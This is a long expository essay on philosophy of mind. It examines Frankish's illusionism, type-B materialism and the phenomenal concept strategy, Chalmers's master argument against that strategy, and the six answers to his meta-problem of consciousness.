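Frankish can avoid the contradiction by distinguishing the two senses. We can conceive of a physical duplicate of a person that lacks phenomenal properties, and in his view everyone already lacks them. Given enough knowledge, however, we could not conceive of a duplicate that lacks a functional inner life. But this reply makes Balog's first objection more pressing, because the inner life that Frankish grants people consists entirely of representations and reactions, which phenomenal realists have always accepted that zombies have.

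### Frankish's arguments for illusionism

Frankish starts from the principle that scientists should not make radical changes to their theories when modest ones will do. He thinks it applies especially strongly here, because the pressure for radical change comes from introspection, which might give people only a partial and distorted view of the same physical reality. This is a reason to prefer illusionism to dualism, but not to the view that phenomenal consciousness is physical, which does not require new physics either.

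Balog considers illusionists too ready to trust science over people's awareness of their own minds, and calls this attitude scientism. Frankish rejects the charge, citing Jay Garfield's work on Vasubandhu, a Buddhist philosopher who held similar views long before modern science. Vasubandhu's example shows that people can reach illusionism without modern science, but Frankish's own argument relies on how well illusionism fits with science.

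Frankish next argues that, given causal closure, non-physical feelings would have no causal role. Some philosophers, such as Galen Strawson, avoid the problem by holding that phenomenal properties are the intrinsic nature of basic physical things, and so play a part in all physical causation. Frankish doubts that this works, and objects that it puts phenomenal properties everywhere to give them a role in human behaviour. But the argument from causal closure doesn't count against reductive materialism either, because if pain is a brain process, it has that process's effects.

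Frankish needs his argument from anomalousness to rule out reductive materialism. He thinks that when a property resists physical explanation, or is detectable only from one perspective, the simplest explanation is that it is an illusion. Phenomenal properties seem to meet both conditions. The explanatory gap, the Mary thought experiment and the conceivability of zombies, which philosophers usually cite as evidence against materialism, would then support illusionism at least as well.

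Resistance to explanation is by itself weak evidence that something is an illusion. Nineteenth-century astronomers could not fully explain Mercury's orbit with Newton's physics, and the anomaly turned out to be real. But astronomers in different places could all measure the anomaly, whereas each person can introspect only their own experience. It therefore matters to the illusionist's argument that phenomenal properties can be detected only by introspection. A reductive materialist can answer that the felt quality of pain is detectable from outside, because a neuroscientist who observes the right brain activity is observing that same quality under another description.

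Frankish adds that if there is even a remote possibility that people are wrong about phenomenal consciousness, there is a strong case for inferring that they are. But a remote possibility is not enough to support this inference. Realists and illusionists both expect people to seem to themselves to be phenomenally conscious, so the inference depends on how plausible each view was beforehand. Someone who initially thinks there is a 1% chance of such a large introspective error should infer that people are making it only if they think real phenomenal properties are even less likely. Dualists don't think these properties are that unlikely, and neither do materialists who think they are physical.

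Frankish argues that people could be wrong about having phenomenal properties, because all awareness of experience depends on representation and representations can be false. He imagines a creature that has phenomenal properties but no introspective representations of them. It could not notice, remember or report these properties, or act on them. He concludes that if people know about their own phenomenal properties at all, they must do so by representing them.

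Chalmers holds that people are directly acquainted with their phenomenal properties. Frankish answers that even if they were, they would still have to represent these properties to think or talk about them, and the certainty of acquaintance would not carry over to what they thought or said. This is a good reason to doubt that people's judgements about experience are infallible, but it does not show that people could be wrong about having phenomenal experience at all.

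Balog's theory makes this gap clearer. She holds that when someone attends to a pain and thinks about how it feels, the pain is part of the concept they are using. On this view, they could not have the thought without the pain, so the thought could not be about a pain that does not exist. Frankish doubts that containment explains anything, because putting iron filings into a representation would not make it represent iron. Balog thinks phenomenal concepts are a special case, in which containing the experience helps determine what the concept refers to. If she is right, people can represent their experiences without being open to the radical error that Frankish's view requires.

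Frankish also makes a debunking argument, that scientists may be able to explain why people believe in phenomenal consciousness without assuming it exists.

### Whether every truth must be transparently explicable

Balog objects mainly that the argument from anomalousness has a hidden premise. Frankish infers that phenomenal properties don't exist from the lack of a physical explanation of them. This inference works, she argues, only if the fundamental truths can transparently explain every truth, so that someone who understood the physics could see why everything else was so. Materialists need not accept that premise. They claim that all facts are physical, which does not guarantee that people will find every physical fact intelligible under every description.

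She also gives a reason to expect an exception here. The concept of water is linked to what water does, so a chemist can explain why H2O is transparent and drinkable. If a phenomenal concept picks out an experience partly by containing it, and not by describing its causes or effects, then information about what the brain does will never seem to explain how the experience feels. People would then find consciousness puzzling whether or not it was physical, so the puzzle would be poor evidence that consciousness is an illusion.

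This objection seriously weakens the argument from anomalousness, although it depends on a disputed theory of phenomenal concepts. Frankish grants that materialists can resist illusionism if they accept an explanatory gap, but says that others may prefer "an explicable illusion to an inexplicable reality". However, illusionists have not yet explained the illusion, a task Frankish calls the illusion problem. In 2016 he offered a research programme instead of a detailed solution.

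### Recent statements of the view

Frankish has changed his account of what illusionists deny. In 2016 he emphasized that phenomenal properties are anomalous. In a footnote to his paper on ethics, he says he now thinks that "irreducible subjectivity is the heart of the matter". A property is irreducibly subjective if only the person having the experience can access it and nobody can describe it in third-person terms.

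Frankish (2025) uses this definition in *Closing the Cartesian Bureau de Change*, a discussion of Walter Veit's book on animal consciousness. He insists that pains, pleasures, tastes and smells are real, and describes them as complexes of perceptual sensitivities and dispositions to react. He criticizes Veit for calling functional states "qualia", and again suggests "quasi-phenomenal properties" as a neutral term for whatever people are tracking when they describe their experiences. Closer to Truth's summary *Frankish's Illusionism*, which Frankish verified in September 2025, quotes his comparison of consciousness to a rainbow, which is real as an optical effect but illusory as a coloured arc located in the sky.

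The new definition makes the denial easier to accept, because many materialists also reject properties that nobody could describe in third-person terms. Frankish challenges them to explain how their view differs from his. His account of everyday talk has also changed. With Lucy he emphasized that people are talking about a fiction, but he now says that talk about what experiences are like concerns something real and important, the pattern of a person's psychological reactions. The two accounts are compatible if people track these reactions but misdescribe them, as in the Penrose case.

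François Kammerer says more bluntly that phenomenal states "are not to be found anywhere in reality" (quoted in Closer to Truth's *Kammerer's Introspective Illusionism*). *Defining consciousness and denying its existence* (Kammerer 2025) responds to the complaint that illusionists attack a position nobody holds. If they define phenomenal consciousness as something physically problematic, many realists will say they never believed in it. If they define it innocently, denying it looks absurd. Kammerer recommends the innocent definition because he thinks the concept it expresses contains problematic assumptions that the definition leaves unstated. He also advises illusionists not to redefine their terms just to keep calling themselves realists.

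Illusionists have not agreed on how the illusion works. In *Illusionism and the distortion thesis*, Gorbachev and Frankish (2025) describe eight ways in which introspection might misrepresent brain processes, but do not argue for any one of them. These differ, for example, in whether a person could dispel the illusion. The word "illusion" is also disputed. Humphrey, whose work Frankish often cites, has argued that sensations are not illusory, because they express a person's real attitude to what is happening to their senses. He calls his position phenomenal surrealism. In a 2026 commentary on the Russian translation of Humphrey's essay, Gorbachev describes this position as illusionism in the language of phenomenal realism.

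## Reductive materialism with weak illusionism: consciousness is physical but not as it seems

Reductive materialists who are weak illusionists can accept that toothaches hurt without adding anything to physics. They identify the pain with a physical or functional state, so they can also accept that it makes people hold their jaws.

The view also avoids a puzzle for dualists. Balog points out in *Disillusioned* that if experiences are distinct from brain processes, one could have existed without the other, so it looks like luck that people who believe they are conscious really are. There is no such coincidence if experiences are brain processes. But materialists still have to explain why an experience seems so unlike a brain process.

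### True identities that nobody could deduce

A truth is a priori if people can know it by reasoning alone, and a posteriori if they need evidence from observation. Chemists had to discover that water is H2O, so this truth is a posteriori. In *Naming and Necessity* (1980), Kripke argued that such identities are also necessary, meaning true in every possible world. If water and H2O are the same substance, no possible world contains one without the other. So a truth can be necessary even if nobody could discover it by reasoning alone.

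Type-B materialists apply this to pain. People have a concept of pain based on how it feels, and neuroscientists have a concept of activity in neurons that respond to injury. If both concepts refer to the same property, then pain cannot occur without the neural activity, or the neural activity without pain, even though people can think of one without thinking of the other.

Kripke himself thought the comparison fails. People who know that water is H2O may still feel that it could have turned out to be something else. He said they are imagining a different substance that looks and tastes like water, which could have filled the lakes but would not have been water. This explanation depends on a difference between water and its appearance. With pain there seems to be no such difference, because anything that felt exactly like pain would be pain. So materialists cannot say that people who imagine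 the neural activity without pain are only imagining it without the appearance of pain.

In *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts*, Papineau agrees that materialists cannot copy the explanation for water, but argues that they don't need to. Someone who believes that Cicero and Tully were two different men will think that one could have existed without the other. They have made a mistake about the actual world, rather than imagined a man who merely resembles Cicero. Papineau thinks that zombies likewise seem possible because pain seems distinct from neural activity in the actual world.

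This answers Kripke's argument, but materialists then have to explain why the mistake persists even in people who accept the evidence for materialism.

Critics raise a related objection about meaning. If chemists had found some other substance in the lakes, "water" would have referred to that substance, but "pain", it seems, would have referred to pain whatever scientists discovered. Some philosophers argue that an identity can be both necessary and a posteriori only if the reference of at least one of its terms depends on such discoveries, as with "water", since otherwise people would already know what both terms refer to. Papineau doubts this rule and adds that, even if it holds elsewhere, phenomenal concepts could be an exception, because people use a pain, or an imagined copy of one, to think about pain. This would explain why the concept seems unable to refer to anything else, without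 implying that people know what pain consists of.

### Experience as a way of representing the world

In *Ten Problems of Consciousness* (1995), Michael Tye identified the way an experience feels with a kind of representational content. When someone looks at a ripe tomato, their visual system represents something red and round in front of them. When they have a toothache, their brain represents a disturbance in the tooth. For Tye, this content must meet three conditions. It must be ready to influence beliefs and desires. It must not require matching concepts, since people can see many more shades of red than they have concepts for. It must also be general enough that two different tomatoes could look exactly alike.

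According to this theory, when people look at a tomato, the redness they notice is a property that their experience represents the tomato as having, so neuroscientists should not expect to find anything red in the brain. If people try to attend to the experience itself, they find themselves looking harder at the tomato. They are wrong to think that the redness is an intrinsic quality of the experience. They may make this mistake only when they reason about what they introspect, so introspection itself need not be at fault.

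A critic can ask why content that is ready to influence beliefs should feel like anything, since the brain also represents colours in ways people never notice. Tye replied by appealing to phenomenal concepts. In *A Theory of Phenomenal Concepts*, he accepts that people who have the full physical story about pain can still sensibly ask why it feels the way it does. He explains such puzzles by saying phenomenal concepts are not physical concepts.

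Peter Carruthers thought that representing the world was not enough to make a state conscious. In the theory he defended in the early 2000s, a visual state feels like something because it is available to the system that people use to think about minds. When someone looks at a tomato, that system can use the state representing red to judge that the person is *seeing* red. Carruthers argued that the state therefore comes to represent the experience of red as well as the redness of the tomato. He called this a higher-order experience. Other higher-order theorists, such as David Rosenthal, require a separate thought about the state. Such a thought might occur when there is no experience for it to be about, a difficulty that Carruthers's theory avoids.

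Carruthers also thinks that experience only seems to have an intrinsic quality. In *Phenomenal Concepts and Higher-Order Experiences*, he denies that there are qualia in the sense of intrinsic properties that do not represent anything. To explain how people can recognize a recurring feeling without such properties, he says that they recognize its higher-order content. He has since replaced this theory with one on which a state is conscious when the brain makes it widely available to systems for reasoning, memory and report.

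### How phenomenal concepts might create the gap

Many materialists commit to neither theory. They say that experiences are brain states or functional states of some kind, and that it is a mistake to think they are anything more. They explain this mistake, and the gap in our knowledge, by the special way people think about their own experiences. In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, Chalmers (2006) follows Stoljar in calling this the phenomenal concept strategy. If it works, materialists can explain in physical terms why the question of why pain hurts seems unanswerable, even if they cannot answer it in those terms.

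Brian Loar introduced the strategy in *Phenomenal States* (1990). He suggested that phenomenal concepts are recognitional concepts, which people use to identify something as "one of those" without a description. For example, a hiker might learn to recognize a kind of cactus without knowing its name or biology. A botanist might have a theoretical concept of the same species, and the two might need evidence to discover that they were thinking about the same plant. In the same way, someone with a toothache can think "that feeling again" without knowing anything about neurons.

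The hiker recognizes the cactus by its appearance, which is distinct from its species. Loar thought that people recognize a feeling by the feeling itself, without a separate appearance in between. He can therefore accept Kripke's point that pain and its appearance are not separate. His view also explains the gap. People get the concept of an experience by having the experience, so Mary cannot have the concept while she is in her room. The concept of pain does not describe what pain does or consists of, so nothing in a complete neuroscience would match it. People therefore could not deduce how pain feels from facts about the brain, even if pain were a brain state.

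On the quotational account, the experience is also part of the thought. Similarly, in the sentence "'Cat' has three letters", the quotation marks contain the word that the writer is referring to. In his 2002 book, Papineau proposed that phenomenal concepts have the form "the experience: ...", where the gap contains either a present experience or an imagined copy of an earlier one. In Balog's version, a pain is part of the concept people use when they attend to it. She contrasts this concept with the concept of an atom, which consists of atoms, like every concept in a human brain, but does not refer to atoms for that reason. The concept of a pain refers to pain at least partly because it contains one.

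Balog thinks this explains why people feel they have direct insight into their experiences. Thinking about a pain in this way has something important in common with being in pain, namely how it feels. The thinker therefore has a substantial grasp of the pain that doesn't depend on knowing its causes or effects, so learning more about these will not seem to explain the feeling.

Papineau later gave up the quotational account, partly because of an objection. Some time after leaving her room, Mary can correctly think, "I am not having or imagining that experience now." If every thought about the experience had to contain the experience or a copy of it, this thought would always be false.

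In Papineau's revised account, someone who sees a bird at the bottom of a garden stores a sensory template, which becomes active again when they see or imagine the bird. They also attach information to the template. They are thinking about an individual bird if they expect the next bird that matches the template to have the same missing claw, and about a species if they only expect it to eat the same seeds. Papineau suggests that people can use the same template to think about the *experience* of seeing the bird. They then attach other information to the template, such as that the experience stops when they close their eyes and becomes fuzzy when they are tired.

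A person can also move this information to a mental file with no sensory element. Mary can use such a file to think that she is not having the experience. In this account, a thought refers to an experience because of the information it gathers, not because of how the thought feels. Papineau accepts that a state with no feel could therefore refer to the same experience in the same way. This account makes it easier to see how a physical system could have such concepts, but it gives up Balog's idea that the feeling helps determine what the concept refers to.

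Another objection is that no concept is available only to people who have had a particular experience. People can talk and think about elms without being able to tell an elm from a beech, because they rely on experts. Perhaps Mary can similarly think about the experience of red by relying on people outside her room. Tye came to accept this argument and abandoned the phenomenal concept strategy in 2009. The dispute continues, and Yousofipour (2026) takes it up in *The Constitutive Nature of Phenomenal Concepts and the Limits of Externalism*. A defender of the strategy can reply that even if Mary shares a concept with everyone else, she still lacks a way of thinking about red experiences that requires a sensory template.

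### The intuition of distinctness

Papineau uses his account to explain the intuition of distinctness, his name for people's resistance to the idea that experiences are physical. When people think of pain by how it feels, they bring at least a faint copy of it to mind. Thinking of neural activity doesn't do this, so they infer that the scientific description leaves the pain out.

Papineau calls this inference the antipathetic fallacy. The description leaves out the pain only in the sense that it does not make anyone feel it. It can still refer to the pain, just as people can think about measles without catching it. His account predicts that people will not have the intuition when they think about pain using a mental file with no sensory element. Papineau says this fits the facts but cites no experiments.

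Not everyone accepts this explanation. Robinson, in *Papineau's Conceptual Dualism and the Distinctness Intuition*, offers one that is compatible with dualism and does not attribute a fallacy to anyone. Kammerer, in *Is the Antipathetic Fallacy Responsible for the Intuition that Consciousness is Distinct...?*, also questions whether the fallacy causes the intuition. Papineau (2019), in *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'*, says he is now open to a range of explanations. Materialism could be true even if every explanation proposed so far were wrong. But the intuition is some evidence for dualism unless materialists can give a good account of why people would have it even if materialism were true.

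### Pereboom's comparison with colour vision

Derk Pereboom's *Consciousness and the Prospects of Physicalism* (2011) considers the possibility that introspection is inaccurate. A ripe tomato looks as though a simple, uniform redness covers its surface, but physicists find only a surface that reflects some wavelengths of light more than others. Many philosophers conclude that vision represents the tomato as having a qualitative nature that it lacks. They can still say that tomatoes are red if they take redness to be a physical property that looks different from how it is.

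Pereboom suggests that introspection might misrepresent experiences in a similar way. When Mary first sees red, she comes to believe that her experience has a certain qualitative nature. If it does not have that nature, her new belief is false, so it is not a truth that was missing from her physical knowledge. She also learns how introspection represents the experience, but a physical theory of introspection might account for that. Pereboom presents this only as an open possibility, but it would still weaken the arguments against materialism, which require Mary to learn a new truth about experience.

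The comparison is weakest at the point Kripke emphasized. Philosophers who deny that the tomato has the simple redness it seems to have often say that this redness is in the viewer's experience. If the experience lacks it too, Pereboom has nowhere else to locate it. Like strong illusionists, he has to say that introspection represents a quality that nothing has, while still maintaining that the experience is phenomenally conscious.

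### Who accepts the label "weak illusionist"

Tye, Carruthers and Loar published these theories before Frankish distinguished weak from strong illusionism, so others gave them the label. It fits Loar poorly, since he wanted to take the way experiences feel "at face value". Papineau uses "weak illusionists" and "standard materialists" for the same group. But he objects to Chalmers calling everyone who rejects dualist intuitions an illusionist, because this groups standard materialists with Dennett and Frankish.

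Balog rejects the label, calling it "a bit tendentious" to describe materialists as illusionists just because they deny dualism. She compares this to calling people "free will illusionists" because they think free will is compatible with determinism.

Balog's complaint is reasonable, because people can have a false belief about their experiences without introspection having misled them. Strictly speaking, only a position like the one Pereboom describes is weak illusionism, since on that position experience itself seems to have features it lacks. Papineau and Balog make the weaker claim that a dualist intuition is false.

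### Chalmers's master argument

Chalmers argues that the phenomenal concept strategy cannot succeed on any account of phenomenal concepts. The strategy requires materialists to explain in physical terms why people have concepts with certain special features. These features must then explain our epistemic situation, which includes whether our beliefs about consciousness are true, justified and informative. For example, they must explain how Mary gains substantial new knowledge when she sees red.

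Chalmers then asks whether we can conceive of exact physical duplicates of people who lack these features.

- If we can, the physical facts do not make it clear why people have the features. The explanatory gap between the brain and consciousness reappears as a gap between the brain and phenomenal concepts.
- If we cannot, zombies must have the features too. But zombies, as we conceive of them, do not share our epistemic situation. When a zombie version of Mary leaves her room, she may become able to sort red things from green ones, but there is nothing it is like for her to see red, and so nothing of that kind for her to learn. The features therefore cannot explain what the real Mary learns.

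The quotational account shows how this works. Suppose an engineer builds a machine that can embed one of its internal states in a larger representation with the form "that state: ...". We would expect the machine to register that it was in this state. But the engineer could replace the state with a different one with the same causal role, and the machine would not register the difference. Chalmers calls this kind of account "thin" because it does not explain how Mary learns what red in particular is like. A "thick" account starts with a felt experience inside the representation, which explains Mary's knowledge but only by assuming what materialists needed to explain.

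Chalmers considers Papineau's 2002 account thin and Loar's thick. Loar assumes that people can be directly aware of a feeling through the feeling itself, but does not say how they could be aware of a neural state in this way.

Papineau accepts both sides of the dilemma and denies that either is a problem. If we think of phenomenal concepts in terms of the feelings they involve, they will seem distinct from anything in the brain, but he can explain this new gap the same way as the original one. If Chalmers raises a further gap about the concepts used in that explanation, Papineau is "happy to go on as long as he is".

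If we think of phenomenal concepts functionally, zombies have them too. Papineau says that a zombie Mary would also have to leave her room to acquire a new concept, and that zombie philosophers would also find materialism hard to believe. He does not think this shows that his explanation leaves out consciousness. If materialism is true, any physical duplicate of a person would be conscious, so zombies are impossible and a poor guide to our own situation.

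This reply does not cover creatures with silicon chips in place of neurons. Materialists who identify consciousness with a biological state must allow that such creatures could work just as people do but lack consciousness. Papineau is inclined to identify consciousness with a functional state, in which case the creatures would be conscious. But he argues that even if they were not, their concepts would refer to their own silicon states just as ours refer to our conscious states, and they would know those states as well as we know ours.

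Carruthers and Veillet make a similar defence in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, arguing that a zombie's beliefs could be true and justified beliefs about some other kind of state. Chalmers answers that people who conceive of a zombie imagine a creature with no inner life, not one with a different inner life that it knows just as well.

Balog replies that we can in principle explain phenomenal concepts physically if we describe them in physical terms. We cannot do so if we describe them in terms of felt experience, but this is the same gap that the strategy predicts.

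Unlike Papineau, she doubts that a purely functional account could explain why people find consciousness puzzling. She imagines yogis who can think directly about certain brain states that do not feel like anything. Their concepts would work much as phenomenal concepts do, but she thinks the yogis would not find these states mysterious. If she is right, Papineau cannot easily maintain that zombies would find materialism hard to believe, since they too would be thinking directly about states with no feel.

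Chalmers concludes from his master argument that the phenomenal concept strategy gives type-B materialism no independent support, and that type-B materialists would do best to accept a gap between the brain and phenomenal concepts. He does not claim that the argument refutes their view. The replies show that someone who already believes experiences are physical can consistently say that phenomenal concepts are physical too, but they do not overturn Chalmers's conclusion. To persuade anyone else, materialists need another argument, such as the causal one.

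### Whether concepts of feelings must misdescribe the brain

In *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, Tartaglia argues that if materialism is true, phenomenal concepts must be radically mistaken. People learn what philosophers mean by the felt redness of an experience by contrasting it with the redness of a flower, which anyone can see. Only the person having the experience can be aware of its felt redness. He concludes that people conceive of felt redness as directly opposed to the physical. If felt redness is really a brain state, either the phenomenal or the physical conception of it is wrong, and a materialist has to say that the phenomenal one is. Tartaglia is still an illusionist but no longer a materialist, so he does not use this argument to defend materialism.

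He also agrees with Frankish that phenomenal concepts describe our experiences rather than merely label them. If they were only labels, he says, nobody would have found consciousness puzzling.

Byrne (2016), in *Do Phenomenal Concepts Misrepresent?*, responds to an earlier version of Tartaglia's argument. He holds that phenomenal concepts represent experiences neither as physical nor as non-physical. People acquire these concepts by attending to their experiences, and it is hard to see how a concept acquired that way could include the idea of the non-physical, a complicated theoretical idea that philosophers developed over centuries. Someone who has both a phenomenal concept of pain and a scientific concept of the same state may not realize that they refer to the same thing. That person is ignorant of a fact, but that does not make either concept wrong.

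Tartaglia had also argued that if pain is neural activity and is no different from how it appears, then this activity is essentially an appearance. Yet a scientist, on his argument, could explain what the activity is without mentioning appearances. Byrne replies that a scientific explanation need not include everything essential to a thing. For example, some philosophers think that an animal could not have had different parents, but a biologist can explain what kind of animal it is without naming its parents. Materialists claim that everything is physical, but they need not claim that physics can explain everything.

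Byrne gives good reasons to doubt that phenomenal concepts contain the idea of being non-physical. He does less to answer the complaint that they present experiences as having a rich positive quality that nobody can find in the brain. Balog answers this complaint better by arguing that a phenomenal concept is rich because it contains the experience rather than describing it. A pain that forms part of a thought does not describe what pain is, so it cannot be a false description of the brain.

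If Balog's account fails, materialists can still follow Pereboom and accept that introspection misrepresents experiences that really exist. Chalmers objects that this view would leave the hard problem unsolved, and Frankish argues that it would leave too little of phenomenal consciousness for a realist to defend.

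## Chalmers: materialists should be strong illusionists, and strong illusionism is false

Chalmers, who is not a materialist, has long said that "if I were a materialist, I would be an illusionist". He thinks strong illusionism is the best position for someone who wants to explain consciousness in physical terms, but that it is false because people really are conscious. He has more sympathy with illusionism than with most materialist theories, and some people who heard about his 2018 article wondered whether he was converting.

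### Why correcting mistakes about consciousness leaves the hard problem

Chalmers objects to weak illusionism because, he argues, the hard problem does not depend on whether consciousness is intrinsic, ineffable or non-physical. Suppose someone with a toothache becomes convinced that the pain's nature is not intrinsic but depends on its relations to other states. They can still ask why being in a state with those relations hurts. If they decide that the pain is complex, or that they could describe it fully in words, they can still ask why it hurts. Chalmers says the problem requires only "the basic fact that there is something it is like to be us".

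Chalmers grants that if the apparent non-physicality of consciousness is an illusion, then consciousness is physical and materialism is true. But learning that pain is some physical process would not explain why that process feels like anything.

Chalmers thinks that some version of weak illusionism is almost certainly true. For example, people's visual experience seems detailed all the way to the edges, which he considers an introspective illusion. Someone who corrects this mistake will have a better idea of what their visual experience is like, but will be no closer to knowing why they have visual experience at all.

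An illusionist who wants to get rid of the hard problem therefore has to deny that there is anything it is like to be us, or say that the idea makes no sense, and both are forms of strong illusionism.

### Whether a functional definition avoids the problem

Some theorists say that phenomenal consciousness exists but define it by its function, for example as whatever causes people to report that they are conscious. On this definition, neuroscientists who found the mechanism behind those reports would have found consciousness, and no hard problem would remain.

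Chalmers agrees that the problem would be gone, but he counts this view as strong illusionism. People ordinarily think about their experiences using phenomenal concepts, and he argues that these are not functional. When someone thinks about how their toothache feels, they are not thinking of it as whatever makes them complain. So a theorist who accepts consciousness only in a functional sense is saying that nothing fits the ordinary concept. This is like saying that ghosts exist, but using "ghosts" to mean whatever makes people report them, such as draughts and shadows.

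In support, Chalmers cites Thomas Nagel's 1970 complaint about David Armstrong's functional definitions of mental states. Nagel said that they made it a mystery why anyone had ever worried about whether other people have minds. If "pain" just meant a state with certain causes and effects, then wondering whether someone else was in pain would be wondering whether they had such a state. Chalmers adds that if the definitions were right, people would also find the hard problem no more troubling than the easy ones. This is good evidence about the ordinary concept, though a functionalist can answer that people do not always understand their own concepts. Papineau agrees with Chalmers that materialists who define consciousness functionally come close to strong illusionism.

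Type-B materialists may also identify consciousness with a functional state, but they do not define it that way. They use the ordinary concept of consciousness, so Chalmers needs a different argument against them.

### The argument that illusionism cannot dissolve the hard problem

To dissolve a problem is to show that there was never anything to solve. Chalmers puts his case in three lines:

1. Illusionists can dissolve the hard problem only if the strong form of their view is true.
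2. The strong form is not true.
3. So illusionists cannot dissolve the hard problem.

The argument is valid, and Chalmers has already defended its first premise. His main reason for the second is that people sometimes feel pain.

Chalmers does not claim that strong illusionism contradicts itself. Some philosophers think it does, because they regard an illusion as an experience, so anyone under the illusion of being conscious would be conscious. Chalmers replies that an illusion can be a false judgement. For example, people can wrongly judge that they have detailed experiences at the edge of their vision without having any experience of detail there. Strong illusionists hold that we make the same kind of mistake whenever we judge that we have an experience.

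A type-B materialist can accept the conclusion and still say that experiences are brain states, that nobody could have deduced this, and that identities need no explanation. To rule out this position, Chalmers relies on arguments he has made elsewhere, including his master argument against the phenomenal concept strategy.

He describes another of these arguments in *Materialism and the Metaphysics of Modality*, a reply to critics of his 1996 book *The Conscious Mind*. The first part of the book's argument is against type-A materialists, and the second is against type-B materialists.

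Chalmers disagrees with type-B materialists about what he calls strong necessities. If pain is a brain state, the two must go together in every possible world, even though nobody could deduce this from the physical facts. Chalmers thinks there are no such necessities. In a later exchange, he reports Papineau's reply that they are everywhere, and that what people can rule out by reasoning has nothing to do with what is possible. If Papineau is right, materialists can defend materialism without dissolving the hard problem.

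### Two ways to understand the hard problem

Chalmers (2020), in *How can we solve the meta-problem of consciousness?*, replied to 39 commentaries on his 2018 article. In one of them, Papineau complains that Chalmers defines ordinary materialism "out of existence". Chalmers ends the 2018 article dissatisfied with both illusionism and non-materialist realism. Papineau is surprised that Chalmers pays so little attention to ordinary materialism, which Papineau says avoids the difficulties of both and has the support of most philosophers of mind.

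Papineau also thinks that Chalmers switches between two versions of the hard problem. One is the problem of explaining how the brain "gives rise to" consciousness. Papineau thinks this wording already assumes that consciousness is not physical. Weak illusionists can reject this assumption, and then they only have to explain why people find it so compelling.

In the other version, the problem is just that nobody can deduce truths about experience from physical truths. Papineau calls this the derivability gap. Ordinary materialists accept the gap but deny that it counts against their view. They do not claim to remove it by correcting people's intuitions, so their failure to do so is not an objection to their view.

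This reply works against some of Chalmers's wording, but he also asks why there is something it is like to be us when certain brain processes occur, without saying that the processes produce anything. Papineau would presumably answer that Chalmers is still asking for an explanation of an identity, and that no such explanation exists.

Some materialists are not satisfied with that answer. Frankish says that scientists may accept an identity on partial evidence but expect to make it intelligible later, and he sees no reason why consciousness should be an exception. He also objects that Balog's theory of phenomenal concepts explains at best why people think experiences could be non-physical, not how they could be physical. On this point, Frankish is closer to Chalmers than to other materialists. *Headlessness without Illusions* (2020) takes Papineau's side, arguing that a weak illusionism based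 on Armstrong's headless woman can explain why consciousness seems puzzling and answer Chalmers's main arguments against type-B materialism.

### Six ways consciousness could be related to our puzzlement about it

Chalmers's reasons for rejecting weak illusionism are part of his attempt to solve what he calls the meta-problem, which is to explain why people believe there is a hard problem of consciousness. More precisely, it is to explain their problem intuitions, which are dispositions to judge that consciousness is specially puzzling, for example that it could not be physical. Chalmers wants the explanation to be in topic-neutral terms, that is, without mentioning consciousness.

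Chalmers thinks the most promising explanation involves a simplified model that the brain has of its own states. When someone looks at a tomato, their brain is in what he calls a lower-order state, a perceptual state that carries information about the tomato. The brain is also in a higher-order state, which represents the person as directly aware of a simple quality, redness. This higher-order state leads the person to judge that their awareness is special and that no physical account could capture it.

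A correct explanation of this kind would still leave open how consciousness is related to the processes it describes. Chalmers lists six answers, the first of which denies that any such explanation exists.

| Option | What it says |
|---|---|
| No solution | Nobody can explain the problem intuitions in topic-neutral terms |
| Correlationism | Consciousness accompanies the processes but does not help cause them |
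| Realizationism | Consciousness does some of the causal work in the processes |
| Strong illusionism | Consciousness does not exist, and the brain only represents people as having it |
| Lower-order view | Consciousness is the perceptual state that the brain is modelling |
| Higher-order view | Consciousness is the state that represents people as having special awareness |

The last two are forms of weak illusionism. Chalmers regards the choice between them and strong illusionism as partly verbal. Supporters of all three can agree that the brain has both kinds of state and that nothing has the simple properties the brain represents, but they disagree about what to call "phenomenal consciousness". Kammerer (2024) also thinks, in *Sentientism Still Under Threat*, that some physicalist theories involve so much illusion that the difference between weak and strong illusionism is merely verbal.

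Chalmers thinks that strong illusionists use the term correctly, because phenomenal concepts purport to pick out the simple properties. He finds the higher-order view especially implausible, because a person thinking about their toothache is thinking about the pain, not about a state in which their brain represents it. He finds the lower-order view more plausible, because phenomenal concepts might refer to whatever states they track, even if they misdescribe those states. He treats this view as a form of type-B materialism and refers readers to his earlier objections.

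Balog argues that this framework favours illusionism over type-B materialism. Chalmers asks for topic-neutral explanations so that people who disagree about consciousness can work on the same problem, but Balog doubts they can succeed. She imagines someone who likes all carnations except bright red ones. Offered a red one, they say, "I don't want this carnation in my house." The sentence does not mention redness, but an explanation of the refusal has to, or it would predict that they would refuse a pink carnation too. Balog thinks that any explanation of why people are puzzled by their experiences, and not by their beliefs, similarly has to mention their direct awareness of experience.

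The example shows that an explanation must include whatever makes the difference, but not that it must use a particular vocabulary. A scientist could explain the refusal by citing the wavelengths of light that the flower reflects, without using the word "red". Balog accepts that neuroscientists could in principle explain the problem intuitions in a similar way. She replies that they would be explaining events in the brain, whereas Chalmers wants to explain judgements people make in ordinary language. For a type-B materialist, these could be the same events under two descriptions, and an explanation that uses one description might not illuminate the events under the other. So even a complete neural explanation that never mentioned consciousness would not show that consciousness was absent.

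Balog is right that Chalmers gives type-B materialism little space. But he does include it, as the lower-order view, and he rejects it because of his earlier arguments, not because of how he defines the meta-problem.

### Realizationism

Chalmers thinks that realizationism is the best option for people who reject materialism. A psychologist might explain someone's behaviour by describing the computations their brain performs, without mentioning neurons. The explanation could be correct even though neurons cause the behaviour. Similarly, a topic-neutral explanation of why people find consciousness puzzling could be correct but incomplete, because it would leave out that consciousness helps cause their puzzlement.

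This could happen in several ways. Interactionist dualists hold that a non-physical mind affects the brain. Some think it does so by collapsing the quantum wave function, which means making a physical system with several possible outcomes settle on one. Panpsychists can say that consciousness is involved in everything matter does. Chalmers is attracted to a version on which phenomenal consciousness plays the causal role whenever information is available to a person for reasoning, report and the control of behaviour.

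This gives realizationism an advantage over correlationism, which seems to make it a matter of luck that people are right to think they are conscious. Realizationists can say that people believe they are conscious partly because they are. Some luck may remain, since it seems that something other than consciousness could have played the same causal role. Chalmers mentions a proposal by Hedda Hassel Mørch that might remove this luck. On a strong version of her view, some causal powers are phenomenal by nature, so nothing without consciousness could have them.

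Chalmers admits that it is "by no means straightforward" to see how consciousness could play exactly the role that realizationism requires. He concludes that neither side has a satisfactory answer to the charge that its view is absurd. Illusionists need to explain how having a mind without phenomenal consciousness could be like *this*, and realists need to explain why the processes that make us puzzled about consciousness essentially depend on it.

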